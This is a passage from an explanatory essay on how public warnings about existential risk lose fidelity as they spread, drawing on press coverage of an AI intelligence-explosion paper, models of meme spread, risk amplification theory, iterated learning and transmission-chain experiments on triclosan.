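# Communicating existential risk to the public: how warnings spread, and what they lose on the way

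## What a warning about catastrophe contains, and how it can change

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity could never recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 for an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*). In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) described existential risks more briefly as those that "threaten the entire future of humanity". Extinction is the plainest case, but the two ideas are not the same. The philosopher Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out some day anyway, if only when the universe runs down, so the catastrophe is dying out early. Researchers also use a looser term, global catastrophic risk,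 which has no single agreed definition, according to the review *Extinction of the human species*. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would surely be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

Anyone who warns the public about an existential risk wants both reach, so that many people get the message, and fidelity, so that what they take away matches what the source claimed. The worry that these goals conflict underlies the fidelity model in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

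Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy, which is how well a claim matches the evidence. A newspaper report that repeats a wrong forecast word for word has perfect fidelity but poor accuracy. The two are especially easy to confuse when the subject is existential risk, because experts dispute many of the claims and nobody can settle them by waiting to see. If a reporter makes a warning about AI milder than the original, the report loses fidelity, even if sceptics are right that the milder version is closer to the truth.

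People forget the exact words and numbers of a long message but keep its gist, or bottom-line meaning. *Developing a gist-extraction typology based on journalistic lead writing*, a study of news about food risks, gives the example of someone who sees three rectangles in a row, sized 30, 20 and 10 centimetres, and later remembers only that they got smaller from left to right. A simple message can be accurate in the same way, as long as people don't come away with the wrong gist, such as that the rectangles got larger. *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions*, a study of flu vaccination, likewise treats gist as the meaningful essence of information and rejects the idea that it is a mental shortcut. It asked people to rate the vaccine's risk simply as none, low, medium or high.

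A message can also reach people intact and change very little, because they agree with it and go back to worrying about something else. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems a person thinks matter, which is different from whether they agree it is a danger. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, and 62.7% agreed. When they had 251 other Americans rank eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Only transport and car crashes ranked lower. The two surveys were twenty months apart and used different people, but the form of the question probably explains most of the gap, because only the ranking required people to place extinction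 above or below other specific issues.

### The six parts of a warning

A full warning covers what could happen, by what mechanism, how likely it is, by when, how sure the source is, and what should be done. Sources can give the same likelihood but differ in how sure they are of it. A forecaster can base a 10% chance of a flood on a century of records, while a 10% chance that a new technology will fail can be little more than a guess.

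A recent example has all six in some form. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) warns about AI systems that take over the research that produces AI systems. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior people at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The abstract is just under two hundred words long.

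| Part | What the abstract contains |
|---|---|
| What could happen | AI outruns society's ability to keep up, people lose control of superhuman systems, checks on power erode |
| Mechanism | AI does more and more AI research until years of progress take months or less (the "intelligence explosion") |
| How likely | No number, only "could" |
| By when | AI does most AI research "within a few years"; no date for the explosion or the harm |
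| How sure | "Preliminary evidence" and "much uncertainty" |
| What should be done | Policymakers should get a view of the automation, find ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare society for one |

The date is easy to misread: it belongs to the automation of research and to nothing after it.

The paper itself contains much more, including a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because the growing workforce of AI researchers outweighs the increasing difficulty of new discoveries, and fades if *r* is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, and calculate that at those values, with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. They call the uncertainty substantial and find mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would stop the process.

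A member of the public can lose all of that and still have the warning, as long as they keep the core content, the parts whose absence would change what they believe or do. The core depends somewhat on the receiver. A legislator who never hears the paper's request for a view inside the companies has missed the point, whereas a schoolteacher might reasonably forget it. The core also depends on the source, since some warnings start out incomplete. The one-sentence statement on AI extinction that researchers and executives signed in 2023 named an outcome and called for making it a priority, but gave no mechanism, odds or date.

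The core can be stated in fewer than fifty words instead of two hundred: "AI may do most AI research within a few years. If that makes progress explode, people could lose control of it. The evidence is early and nobody knows the odds, but governments should start looking inside the companies now." This version is crude and leaves out the erosion of checks on power and all the expected benefits, but it still includes something under each of the six headings.

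### Four ways a warning changes

A retelling distorts a message when it changes the meaning, rather than only leaving out detail. Press coverage of the paper by Chan and colleagues has examples of both.

**A report can drop part of the warning.** In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, for the news site Axios, Olson (2026) reported the paper under the headline "AI pioneers warn of an 'intelligence explosion'". The headline includes the mechanism but no harm, date or remedy. It omits more than it distorts, since to "warn of" something is not to claim that it will happen. But a reader who stops there learns that eminent people are worried without learning what they want done, which is the core of the warning for anyone in a position to act. Even a short summary can include that request. In *The window for action may close*, for The Next Web, Stan (2026) wrote in one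 sentence that automation "could trigger" an explosion and that the scientists "urge governments to act".

**A hedge disappears.** Chan and colleagues write that "some tentative extrapolations" point to the automation of months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. In the Korean press, 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, reported that the researchers thought most such projects could be automated within two years. The date is about right and "could" is still there, but "tentative" is gone, so a trend line the researchers mention becomes a forecast they stand behind. The change is small in this case, because elsewhere in the paper they do expect much more automation soon. It would matter if 2028 passed without the predicted automation, because readers would then hold a failed prediction against people who had committed themselves to less. Changing "could" to "will" is far more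 serious, because "could" is the abstract's only indication of how likely the outcome is.

**A conditional becomes a prediction.** The paper argues that if automation triggers an explosion, people could lose control. Someone might retell this as "AI is about to start improving itself and we will lose control", which drops the "if" and changes "could" to "will". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an explosion is 30% and the chance of losing control, given an explosion, is 20%. The chance of losing control by this route is then 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. A listener who misses the "if" would put it at 20%, and one who hears "will" has no reason to think it less than certain. The policy proposals also apply at the "if", since the authors want governments to be able to constrain an explosion. Dropping the "if" nearly always alters the core of the warning. Headline writers can keep it, as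 the page title of the Axios story did.

**A new claim is added.** Extra facts are often harmless, such as a reporter's note that there were 22 authors, but an addition can also change the outcome being warned about. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), a September 2026 report for the news site Semafor, had a summary line quoting the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Losing control of AI for good might lead to extinction, or to a world where people survive but no longer decide much. The headline covers several people, some of whom may well have meant extinction, but a hurried reader will think Christiano warned of extinction, which his quoted words do not mention.

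The Korean report is harder to judge. Its second sentence gives human extinction as the worst outcome of an intelligence explosion. The paper's abstract never mentions extinction, but the body does once, describing the extreme end of a range of outcomes as "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". The claim is therefore new compared with the abstract but not with the full paper, although 정 dropped "marginalization" and moved extinction from deep in the text to the top of the story. Anyone measuring fidelity has to decide first which text counts as the source.

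### Why existential risks are hard to convey

All this can happen to a warning about a bridge, but warnings about existential risk face further difficulties, beginning with the lack of precedent. A hurricane forecaster can point to the last hurricane, whereas human extinction is "unprecedented, abstract, vast", in the words of Coleman and colleagues. People tend to judge a risk by the examples that come to mind, and *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) notes the argument that this leads them to neglect new kinds of danger and very large ones.

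Their own experiments suggest that listeners do not fill in the missing part themselves. They asked British participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's future, the step from 80% to 100% is the worse one, because only that step rules out recovery. Among the 213 people in the basic version who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 23% judged that step the worse of the two. Adding a short text about the long-term consequences raised the share to 50% in a separate group, and describing a very long and happy future raised it to 77%. An American sample showed the same pattern at somewhat lower levels. How bad extinction would be is a moral question on which philosophers differ, so none of these people had a fact wrong. But a communicator who omits "and we could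 never recover" omits what makes the risk existential, and most listeners won't notice.

Future catastrophes also lack identifiable victims, though this obstacle may be smaller than it looks. In 1987, strangers sent more than $700,000 after a girl known as Baby Jessica fell down a well in Texas, but nobody can photograph the people an engineered pandemic might kill in 2060. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) did not find that charity appeals about one victim work better than appeals about many, and *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (Schubert and Caviola, 2024) lists other studies of the effect that did not replicate.

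Warnings about catastrophe also contain probabilities, which are often small and always open to dispute. In surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, close to the 6% median in an earlier survey of 80 specialists. But the public's estimates shift easily. In a later experiment by the same researchers, the median was 12% in an untrained group and 5% in a group that had just spent ten to fifteen minutes learning to multiply probabilities by stakes. The training gave no new information about the risk, so many of these answers are unlikely to be settled beliefs.

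The last difficulty is scope neglect, the failure of concern to grow in proportion to the size of a problem. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues collected 1,205 questionnaires in two shopping malls near Atlanta. The researchers described migrating waterfowl that die in open ponds of waste oil, and asked what people would pay to have the ponds covered. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. Among the 855 answers in the final comparison, the average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group. The researchers detected no effect from the hundredfold difference in the number of birds saved.

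The oil company Exxon paid for this work after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, when it faced damage claims that might rest on surveys of this kind. It stood to benefit from a finding that such surveys are unreliable. One of the researchers later wrote that Exxon had no influence on the design, and other teams have found similar insensitivity, but the study tested hypothetical payments for ducks and geese, not real donations for people. The result also may not reflect indifference, since each person saw a single number and had nothing to compare it with. Schubert and Caviola report that people become more sensitive to scale when they see the options side by side, but most real appeals arrive one at a time. After the disasters of 2010, donors gave $3.1 billion to Haiti, where about 3 million people were affected, and $2.1 billion to Pakistan, where 20 million were. That is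 roughly $1,000 per person affected in Haiti and $100 in Pakistan. Other differences between the disasters must account for some of the gap, but scope neglect probably played a part.

Coleman and colleagues tested the side-by-side remedy on extinction with 1,000 Americans. Participants said how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be society's top priority. Half first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million, which cut the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. By this measure, the comparison helped people take in the scale of extinction, but it did not detectably change how they weighed it against healthcare, education and other current issues.

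### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Theories of communication offer reasons why a simple idea might spread faster than an accurate one, but do not show that it does. Transmission chains, in which each participant retells a message to the next as in the telephone game, show what is lost and what is added. Experiments that compare different wordings of a message can show whether caveats reduce its audience or which version changes more minds, at least among people paid by a researcher to read it. Records of clicks, shares and press coverage show what spread in real life, but not what anyone understood. Case histories follow a single warning for years, through its retellings and sometimes to the event itself, but cannot show what would have happened if it had been worded differently. Campaigns show what happened after a deliberate attempt to warn the public, and surveys show what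 the public believes, but neither can easily establish which message, if any, was responsible.

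## Theories of why simple ideas spread further

Kerry Vaughan set out the fidelity model in 2017 to guide the Centre for Effective Altruism. Vaughan worried more about people hearing the words correctly but never learning the other ideas that give them their meaning than about people mishearing the words, as players do in the telephone game.

One example is earning to give, taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. The full argument depends on who would take the job otherwise, what the donor is unusually good at, and what skills the work builds. It filled a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page master's thesis. Newspapers gave it headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had popularised the idea but thought only a minority of people should follow it. It later complained that people knew the organisation mainly for this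 advice and that some had stayed away as a result.

Vaughan judged a medium by how many ideas it can convey, how deeply a speaker can explain them, whether the speaker learns what the listener has understood, and whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds. A long conversation in person does well on all four counts, while a political argument on Twitter does badly on them all. The Centre for Effective Altruism, in *Models of Community Building*, concluded that it should rely less on mass media and more on local groups, meetings in person and detailed research.

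The advice also assumes that hearing a crude version of an idea first can put off people who might have been won over by the full version. This matters only if the full version would appeal to many people, which is far from obvious for a warning about human extinction. The full version contains more doubt, more technical detail, and a list of proposals that some people will dislike.

### A budget of five words

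*You Get About Five Words* (Arnold, 2019) estimates how much text a group can use to coordinate, counting only what everyone in the group has taken in and knows the others have taken in. A hundred colleagues may each read several books in a year, but they won't all read the same ones.

| People to coordinate | What they can all take in |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 4.3 million words a year, at three hours of talk every working day |
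| 10 | About 200,000 words, or a few books |
| 100 | Several blog posts |
| 1,000 | One blog post |
| Thousands | About five words |

Arnold admits at the start of the post that its numbers are made up or poorly sourced, and asks readers to take it "seriously but not literally". The five-word limit is easy to refute if taken literally, since millions of drivers share far more than five words of traffic law. They learn it because they have to pass a test on it and would crash without it. How many words a large group can share depends on how much effort people will make to learn them, and most people won't make any effort to learn a warning about the end of the world.

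The post grew out of a misunderstanding. People in effective altruism were then repeating that the movement was "talent constrained", meaning that organisations needed certain rare skills more than they needed money. Many readers took it to mean that any reasonably talented applicant would get a job, and they were angry when they didn't get one. The 80,000 Hours article behind the phrase was fairly careful, though Arnold reread it and was not sure that it spelled out this distinction. The group later published a clarification.

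In later discussion, Arnold concluded that an idea should "degrade gracefully", meaning that a communicator should include all the nuance but also make sure that the title alone does no harm to people who read nothing else. "Talent constrained" fails that test, while "short of a few rare skills" would have passed it with four more words.

One critic thought Arnold was telling people to organise around slogans, when the same facts could just as well be a reason to grow slowly and keep standards up. Arnold replied that growing carefully was closer to what he had meant. Another critic argued that the leader of a mass movement is responsible for the effects of the five-word version, but a researcher has enough to do in getting the theory right and explaining it to anyone with the time to learn. Arnold agreed that his point applied more to mass movements. This division of labour is reasonable,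 but people who warn about existential risk often do both jobs at once. Chan and colleagues, for example, published a technical paper about returns to research effort that also asked governments to act.

### Silence and ambiguity

In a reply on the movement's forum, a campaigner who had trained more than 500 activists in social media accepted Vaughan's model but rejected the conclusion that careful people should avoid short formats because they distort ideas. The campaigner argued that people will discuss effective altruism on Twitter whether or not its organisations take part. If the organisations are absent, newcomers learn about the movement from its opponents, or from friendly people who have got it slightly wrong. Twitter would still be a poor place for nuance, but an official account could post the best available short version of the movement's ideas and correct the worst ones.

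The campaigner offered experience rather than data, but the objection is a good one because it corrects the comparison. A communicator considering a thirty-second video about AI should compare it with what viewers already believe about AI, much of it from films, rather than with a book they would never open.

Vaughan also later made an exception for the idea of giving to effective charities. Some misunderstandings do less harm than others, and Vaughan thought this idea was fairly safe to spread widely because it resembles things people already believe and earlier attempts to spread it had caused no visible trouble.

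A harsher criticism is that the simple version can be a different message. For *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, Gleiberman (2023) followed the effective altruism movement's public forums and websites for four years without taking part, and analysed 4,836 texts from them. She argues that from the beginning the movement told the general public about proven charities for the world's poor, while its committed members cared most about AI and existential risk, and that phrases such as "doing good" covered both. Newcomers joined for the charities, and the movement then recruited some of them to work on AI and existential risk. In 2012, the year of the movement's formal launch, its co-founder William MacAskill wrote approvingly that new members often start with global poverty or animal suffering and are later convinced by the case for reducing existential risk.

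The texts Gleiberman studied are good evidence that the two messages existed side by side. They are weaker evidence of a strategy, since the leaders discussed both messages in public and often complained that outsiders misunderstood them. The leaders may also have started with the simpler message for the same reason teachers start with easy material. Gleiberman did not interview members because she expected them to be less candid with her than on their own forums, so the question of motive remains open.

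Ambiguity also helps simple messages spread, because each listener can agree with their own reading of a vague phrase. "AI safety" may be one such phrase. One person takes it to mean stopping chatbots from giving dangerous medical advice, and another takes it to mean preventing human extinction. A campaigner can count both as supporters until the two have to agree on a law.

### Which versions survive

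*Memetic downside risks* (Aird, 2020) treats retelling as a kind of evolution. People copy ideas, change them in the process, and pass on some versions more than others. Aird expects ideas to evolve towards simplicity, salience, usefulness and perceived usefulness. A memetic downside risk is the chance that a good idea does harm through the versions that evolve from it.

Simple versions are easier to remember and explain. Aird uses "salience" to mean that a version stands out, for example because it is frightening, rather than that people rank an issue highly. He imagines an AI researcher who gives careful reasons for concern and describes ways to reduce the danger. Many newspapers report the researcher's views, and readers mostly share the stories that have a picture of the Terminator and a headline about extinction within twenty years. Other newspapers then copy those stories.

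Useful versions of an idea spread because people recommend what works. When engineers improve a method of microscopy, for example, the better method replaces the old one. But people often can't tell whether an idea is useful, so a version can also spread by seeming useful. A report that a drug cures cancer looks more useful than a report that it helped in one small exploratory study, and the first will attract more attention from patients, journalists and even other scientists. Hedges are therefore at risk of being dropped because they take up space, make the story duller, and make the finding look less useful.

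Usefulness can counteract the other three. People have a reason to keep a message's qualifications if they must act on it and will quickly find out whether it was right. A sailor who leaves the time out of a storm warning will soon be corrected. Someone who retells a warning about an event that may never come gets no such correction, so which versions spread depends mostly on appearances.

Aird presents the scheme as largely speculative. Its terms are also so loose that almost any version that spreads can afterwards be called simple, striking, useful or useful-looking. Testing the scheme would require predicting which version of a new warning will spread furthest.

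### Winning by chance

The version of an idea that spreads furthest may not need any advantage over the others. In a 2012 model of Twitter by Lilian Weng and colleagues, messages have no content, so none can be simpler or truer than another. Users have limited attention and pass on messages they see.

*Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity* (2013) simplifies the earlier model. A "meme" here is anything people copy, such as a hashtag. In the simpler version, each user's screen holds one message. When a user posts, the message on their screen replaces the ones on their followers' screens. Occasionally, a user invents a new message.

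Suppose everybody has ten followers, follows ten people, and posts equally often. If a new message is on only one person's screen, the next post to affect it is equally likely to come from that person or from any of the ten people they follow. A post by any of those ten replaces the message, while a post by the screen's owner copies it to ten more screens. So ten in eleven new messages disappear before anyone shares them, and one in eleven reaches eleven screens. The average number of screens per message doesn't grow, because a one-in-eleven chance of gaining ten screens balances a ten-in-eleven chance of losing one. But a message on eleven screens has eleven chances to be shared again, so after many rounds most messages have disappeared and a few have spread widely.

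The same balance holds later on. If a red message fills 60% of screens and a blue one 40%, each replaces the other at a rate proportional to 0.6 × 0.4, so neither has an advantage, and which one ends up dominant is a matter of chance.

Weng and colleagues built a more realistic version. According to the Indiana University release *Whether tweets live or die depends more on network, competition for attention* (2012), the team could vary how scarce attention was by changing how long simulated users kept old posts. The Journalist's Resource reports that the simulation produced viral patterns like those in about 120 million real retweets by 12.5 million users. On the research group's web page, CNetS's *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention*, Weng describes the finding as an explanation that works "without the need to assume different intrinsic values among ideas".

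The researchers showed that a very unequal distribution of popularity is not evidence that appeal matters. They did not deny that it can matter, and real messages do differ in appeal. Similarly, finding that the ten most successful warnings of the past decade are all short does not show that being short helped them spread. If nearly all warnings on a platform are short, nearly all those that succeed by luck will be short too.

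A later attempt to add message quality to the model produced a faulty result. In *Limited individual attention and online virality of low-quality information*, Qiu, Oliveira and colleagues (2017) gave messages different levels of quality and concluded that bad information was just as likely to go viral as good. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in January 2019 at their request. As Vice reported, they had found a software bug and had used erroneous data, and the conclusion did not hold after they corrected the errors. In a more cautious abstract, Qiu and colleagues claim only that good information has "little advantage". People still repeat the stronger claim, but it needs better support than this work provides.

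### Amplification by institutions

Twitter users in these models are all alike, but real warnings pass through laboratories, newspapers, regulators and campaign groups, each with its own reasons to make a risk look larger or smaller. Researchers at Clark University and the institute Decision Research introduced the social amplification of risk framework in 1988 to describe this whole process. The framework is mainly meant to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause uproar, while others they consider serious cause little concern.

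In *The social amplification of risk framework*, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) call every person or organisation that handles a warning an amplification station. A station notices only some of the signals that reach it, then interprets those, draws inferences, attaches values to them and perhaps changes its behaviour. Other people react to that behaviour, and the effects spread as ripples, such as lower house prices near a waste site, higher insurance charges, new regulations and a loss of public trust in similar technologies elsewhere. Attenuation is the opposite of amplification, and Kasperson and colleagues' examples of it include radon gas, smoking and car accidents.

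People's responses to a warning can change the danger itself. If people refuse a vaccine because they hear it is harmful, the disease becomes more common, which puts their neighbours at risk too. Institutions can also make a warning seem more serious without changing its wording, as when a government evacuates a town. On this account, simplicity is only one of many influences on how far a warning spreads, and perhaps a small one.

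Critics say nobody can test the framework, because it attributes a warning's spread to amplification by some station and its fading to attenuation, so no outcome could count against it. Kasperson and colleagues answer that it is a framework, not a theory, and that it can help organise what researchers know without predicting anything. The evidence partly supports them. Researchers who applied it to the American opioid crisis found that it helped them understand why the public reacted so weakly before 2011, but was of little use for predicting when a society will respond badly. It also offers little help to someone deciding how to word a warning.

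A second complaint, from the anthropologist Steve Rayner, is that the framework treats the expert's estimate as the true risk and everything that happens afterwards as distortion. This confuses fidelity to the expert's estimate with accuracy. When the public worries more than the experts, it may be exaggerating the risk, or the experts may have left out something important. Some later researchers therefore ask only how groups come to hold views that other groups dispute. This avoids the bias towards experts, but it leaves the researchers unable to say that a warning has been exaggerated.

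### Drift towards what listeners expect

A more exact theory comes from the study of language. Children learn to speak from people who learned the same way, a process linguists call iterated learning. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens along a chain of such learners if each one uses Bayes' rule to combine new evidence with a prior, which is what the learner already believed. The prior can come from instinct, culture, or everything else a person has heard.

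The theory applies to any belief that people infer from one another's words. For example, there might be two stories about a danger, a simple one and an accurate one. Each learner initially gives the simple story an 80% chance of being true and the accurate one 20%. A teller sends one message, which fits the story they believe 90% of the time and the other story 10% of the time.

If the message supports the accurate story, the learner calculates:

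0.9 × 0.2 ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 69%

If it supports the simple story, the chance that the accurate one is right falls to 0.02 ÷ 0.74, or about 3%. The learner then picks a story at random according to these chances, so someone who gives the accurate story a 69% chance of being right adopts it 69% of the time. This rule is called sampling from the posterior, and Griffiths and Kalish point out that people often match probabilities in this way in learning experiments.

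If the source believes the accurate story, the first receiver gets a fitting message nine times in ten and has a 0.9 × 69% + 0.1 × 3%, or about 63%, chance of adopting the story. If a teller believes the simple story, the next person has a 9% chance of ending up with the accurate one. The second receiver's chance is therefore 0.63 × 63% + 0.37 × 9%, or about 43%, and the third receiver's is 32%. After *n* links the chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.532ⁿ. As *n* grows, this falls towards 20%, the probability learners gave the accurate story before anyone told them anything.

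Griffiths and Kalish proved that this holds in general for learners who sample, so long as beliefs can change in both directions along the chain. The source influences the chain once, whereas the prior gets another chance at every link. Clearer messages only slow the drift. The rule by which people choose a story matters much more, as these chances that a receiver holds the accurate story show:

| Learners | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | In the long run |
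|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample; messages right 90% of the time | 63% | 43% | 32% | 20% |
| Sample; messages right 99% of the time | 95% | 91% | 86% | 20% |
| Pick the likelier story; messages right 90% of the time | 90% | 82% | 76% | 50% |
| The same, but the prior for the simple story is 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When messages are right 99% of the time, the accurate story still has a 63% chance after ten links, as good as after one link in the original case. Learners who always pick the likelier story accept whichever one the message supports, so in the long run the two stories become equally common and the prior has no effect. But if their prior for the simple story rises to 95%, one message is never enough to persuade them otherwise, and the accurate story is lost at the first listener. This case is the most worrying for anyone warning of something without precedent.

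The simple story wins here because the example assumes that people expect it, not because the mathematics favours simplicity. In a community that already expected disaster, a cautious warning would drift towards disaster, and a chain that started from the simple story would become more accurate, from zero up to 20%. The result also assumes that each person hears only from the previous one. A listener who reads the original report is in the same position as the first person in the chain, and one who hears from two independent witnesses has more evidence than the example allows. *Iterated Learning* (Kalish, 2007) reports an experiment in which people in chains learned how one quantity depends on another, and their answers drifted towards what the learners were inclined to expect. Retellings of warnings are messier, and other experiments have measured how much they lose at each step.

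The linguist Simon Kirby and colleagues had put more weight on a bottleneck, the limited number of sentences a child hears before having to speak. A language made of reusable parts gets through the bottleneck more easily, because a learner can pick up the parts from a few examples and combine them. Griffiths and Kalish showed that drift can happen without a bottleneck, but the bottleneck explains why a shortened message sometimes keeps its structure, which their two-story case does not.

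A village that needs to warn of flood, fire or raiders from the north, south or west has nine possible warnings. The easiest language to learn has one word, "danger", for all nine. The hardest has nine unrelated words. A third language has three words for the threats and three for the directions, so villagers learn six words and can express every combination, even one nobody has heard before. If villagers only have to remember and repeat the warning, they will settle on "danger". If they have to run the right way, they need the direction, and the six-word language is the easiest of the three that provides it. Pressure to be short destroys this structure when it acts alone, but combined with pressure to be useful, it produces a compact structure. Kirby and colleagues explain the structure of human languages by these two pressures together.

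Most people have no use for the details of a warning about AI, so "AI is dangerous" serves them as well as a version that includes the conditions and the remedy. But a legislator with a vote next week needs to know what to vote for. If the theory about languages also applies to warnings, the conditions and the remedy will last longest among people who have a use for them.

### When a distorted version is worth spreading

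Under all these theories, a communicator must choose between reaching many people who retain little and reaching fewer who retain a lot. Suppose, with invented figures, that a television item reaches a million people and 2% of them retain the core content, while a long podcast reaches 50,000 and 60% of them retain it. The podcast would then get the core content across to 30,000 people, somewhat more than the television item's 20,000.

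But television also leaves 980,000 people with a distorted version of the warning, compared with 20,000 for the podcast. If each person who keeps the core counts as 1 and each of the others counts as *v*, television is worth 20,000 + 980,000*v* and the podcast is worth 30,000 + 20,000*v*. *v* is positive if the distorted version still does some good and negative if it does harm.

| Value of a distorted version (*v*) | Television | Podcast |
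|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 118,000 | 32,000 |
| 0 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| −0.1 | −78,000 | 28,000 |

The two are equal when *v* is about 0.01. If the garbled version does a fiftieth as much good as the real one, television is the better choice. If it does no good, the podcast is better, and if it does harm, television can be worse than saying nothing. The fidelity figures of 2% and 60% aren't enough to choose between them, because almost everything depends on what the other 98% of the television audience believe and do.

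"AI could get out of hand and the government should keep an eye on it" leaves out the mechanism, the odds and the date, but a voter who believes it may accept a sensible law, so *v* is probably well above 0.01. For "AI will kill us all by 2028", *v* could easily be negative, since the message may frighten people without doing any good and will discredit its source if 2028 passes without a catastrophe. Most of the 980,000 will forget what they saw, which pulls the average towards zero but doesn't change its sign. As the campaigner's defence of social media implies, *v* has to be measured against what these people would otherwise have believed.

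People who evaluate videos about AI risk have since tried to put real numbers on this trade-off. Any such calculation treats viewers as interchangeable, which suits a campaign that needs votes or donations. It is much less suited to a campaign for a technical regulation, where the outcome may depend on forty legislators and their staff, who are little affected by how many other people watched.

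## Experiments that pass a warning from person to person

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett made the transmission chain famous in 1932. He had British participants retell a Native American story one after another, and it gradually changed to fit their own culture. More than eighty years later, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) used the method in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* to track both facts about a hazard and people's worry about it.

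The hazard was triclosan, a widely used but controversial antibacterial agent. In each of 15 sessions, the first participant spent 18 minutes reading six online articles about it. The researchers then switched off the computer and brought in a second participant, and the two talked about triclosan for as long as they liked. The first person then left and a third came in to hear about it from the second, and this continued in a chain of up to ten people. Only one participant had heard of triclosan beforehand, and that person couldn't answer basic questions about it.

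Moussaïd and colleagues divided the recorded conversations into 61 units of information, such as a reported link to heart disease in mice. In the chain they describe in detail, the first speaker mentioned 30 units and the second passed on 13 of them. Only three reached the end, all distorted. People also added seven new units along the way, which accounted for two of the five units left at the end.

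Across all the chains, losses were heaviest at the first two handovers. After that, each unit had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each link, so about a fifth of the remaining units would be left after seven more links. Personal anecdotes lasted no longer than side effects or lists of products that contain triclosan. According to Aird's evolutionary account, the striking material should last longer, but 15 chains may be too few to detect a difference.

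The chains also became less alike. The researchers compared pairs of chains at the same position and calculated what share of the units in one was missing from the other. This share averaged 53% among the first speakers, who had all read the same articles, and 87% at the tenth position. By then one chain centred on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding, and a third on environmental damage.

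### Why the alarm outlived the facts

The researchers also marked every sentence as negative, positive or neutral about triclosan. Both negative and positive statements were lost along the chain, but the positive ones were lost faster. The fitted curves imply that about 24% of the negative statements and 11% of the positive ones remained by the tenth position.

A judgment that something is dangerous is easier to pass on than a specific fact, because almost any detail the listener remembers can convey it. A listener who has forgotten whether the mice got cancer or heart disease still knows that the news was bad, and can say so with a different example. Speakers also added their own judgments. Those more worried about triclosan tended to keep negative statements and drop positive ones, although the correlation was weak (0.25).

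Their listeners then became more or less worried depending on what they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues describe the change with an equation:

worry after = worry before + *s* × (message − worry before)

Worry and the message each have a score from 0 to 1. The message's score is the share of its positive and negative statements that are negative. The influence factor *s* is 0 for someone who ignores the message and 1 for someone who adopts it completely, and the researchers estimated it at 0.45.

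Suppose a listener starts with a worry level of 0.40 and hears four negative statements and one positive one, which gives the message a score of 0.80. Her new worry level is 0.40 + 0.45 × (0.80 − 0.40), or 0.58. She is now more likely to dwell on the dangers when she speaks, which worries the next person. She may have forgotten most of the facts by then, but her opinion is enough to keep spreading the worry.

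The researchers' equation omits a constant of −0.14 that was part of the line they fitted to their results. With the constant included, the listener ends up at only 0.44. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers estimated people's initial worry. Nobody knew what triclosan was, so they asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics instead.

They also simulated longer chains, in which speakers added and dropped statements to suit their own level of worry. After 50 retellings, messages were strongly negative or positive, and the group's initial leaning mattered much more than the original message. Even a neutral message in a neutral group could become strongly negative or positive by chance. The learners in Griffiths and Kalish's theory only drift back to what they already expected, whereas these simulated groups became more extreme. That shift toward extremes depends on the rule the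 researchers chose for adding and dropping statements, and none of their real chains had more than 12 people.

The articles account for some of the alarm. Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, used the same six articles and rated 36% of the statements in them as negative and only 9% as positive. Of the statements that took a side, then, about 80% were negative before the chains began. People who came away worried had understood the articles correctly, whether or not the articles were right about triclosan.

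Popovic and colleagues tested whether stress changes how people handle a warning. About half of their 141 participants first gave a speech to two interviewers in white coats and counted backwards in steps of 17. The others made notes for a speech nobody would hear and counted silently in steps of one. Everyone then read the articles and wrote a message about triclosan for another person.

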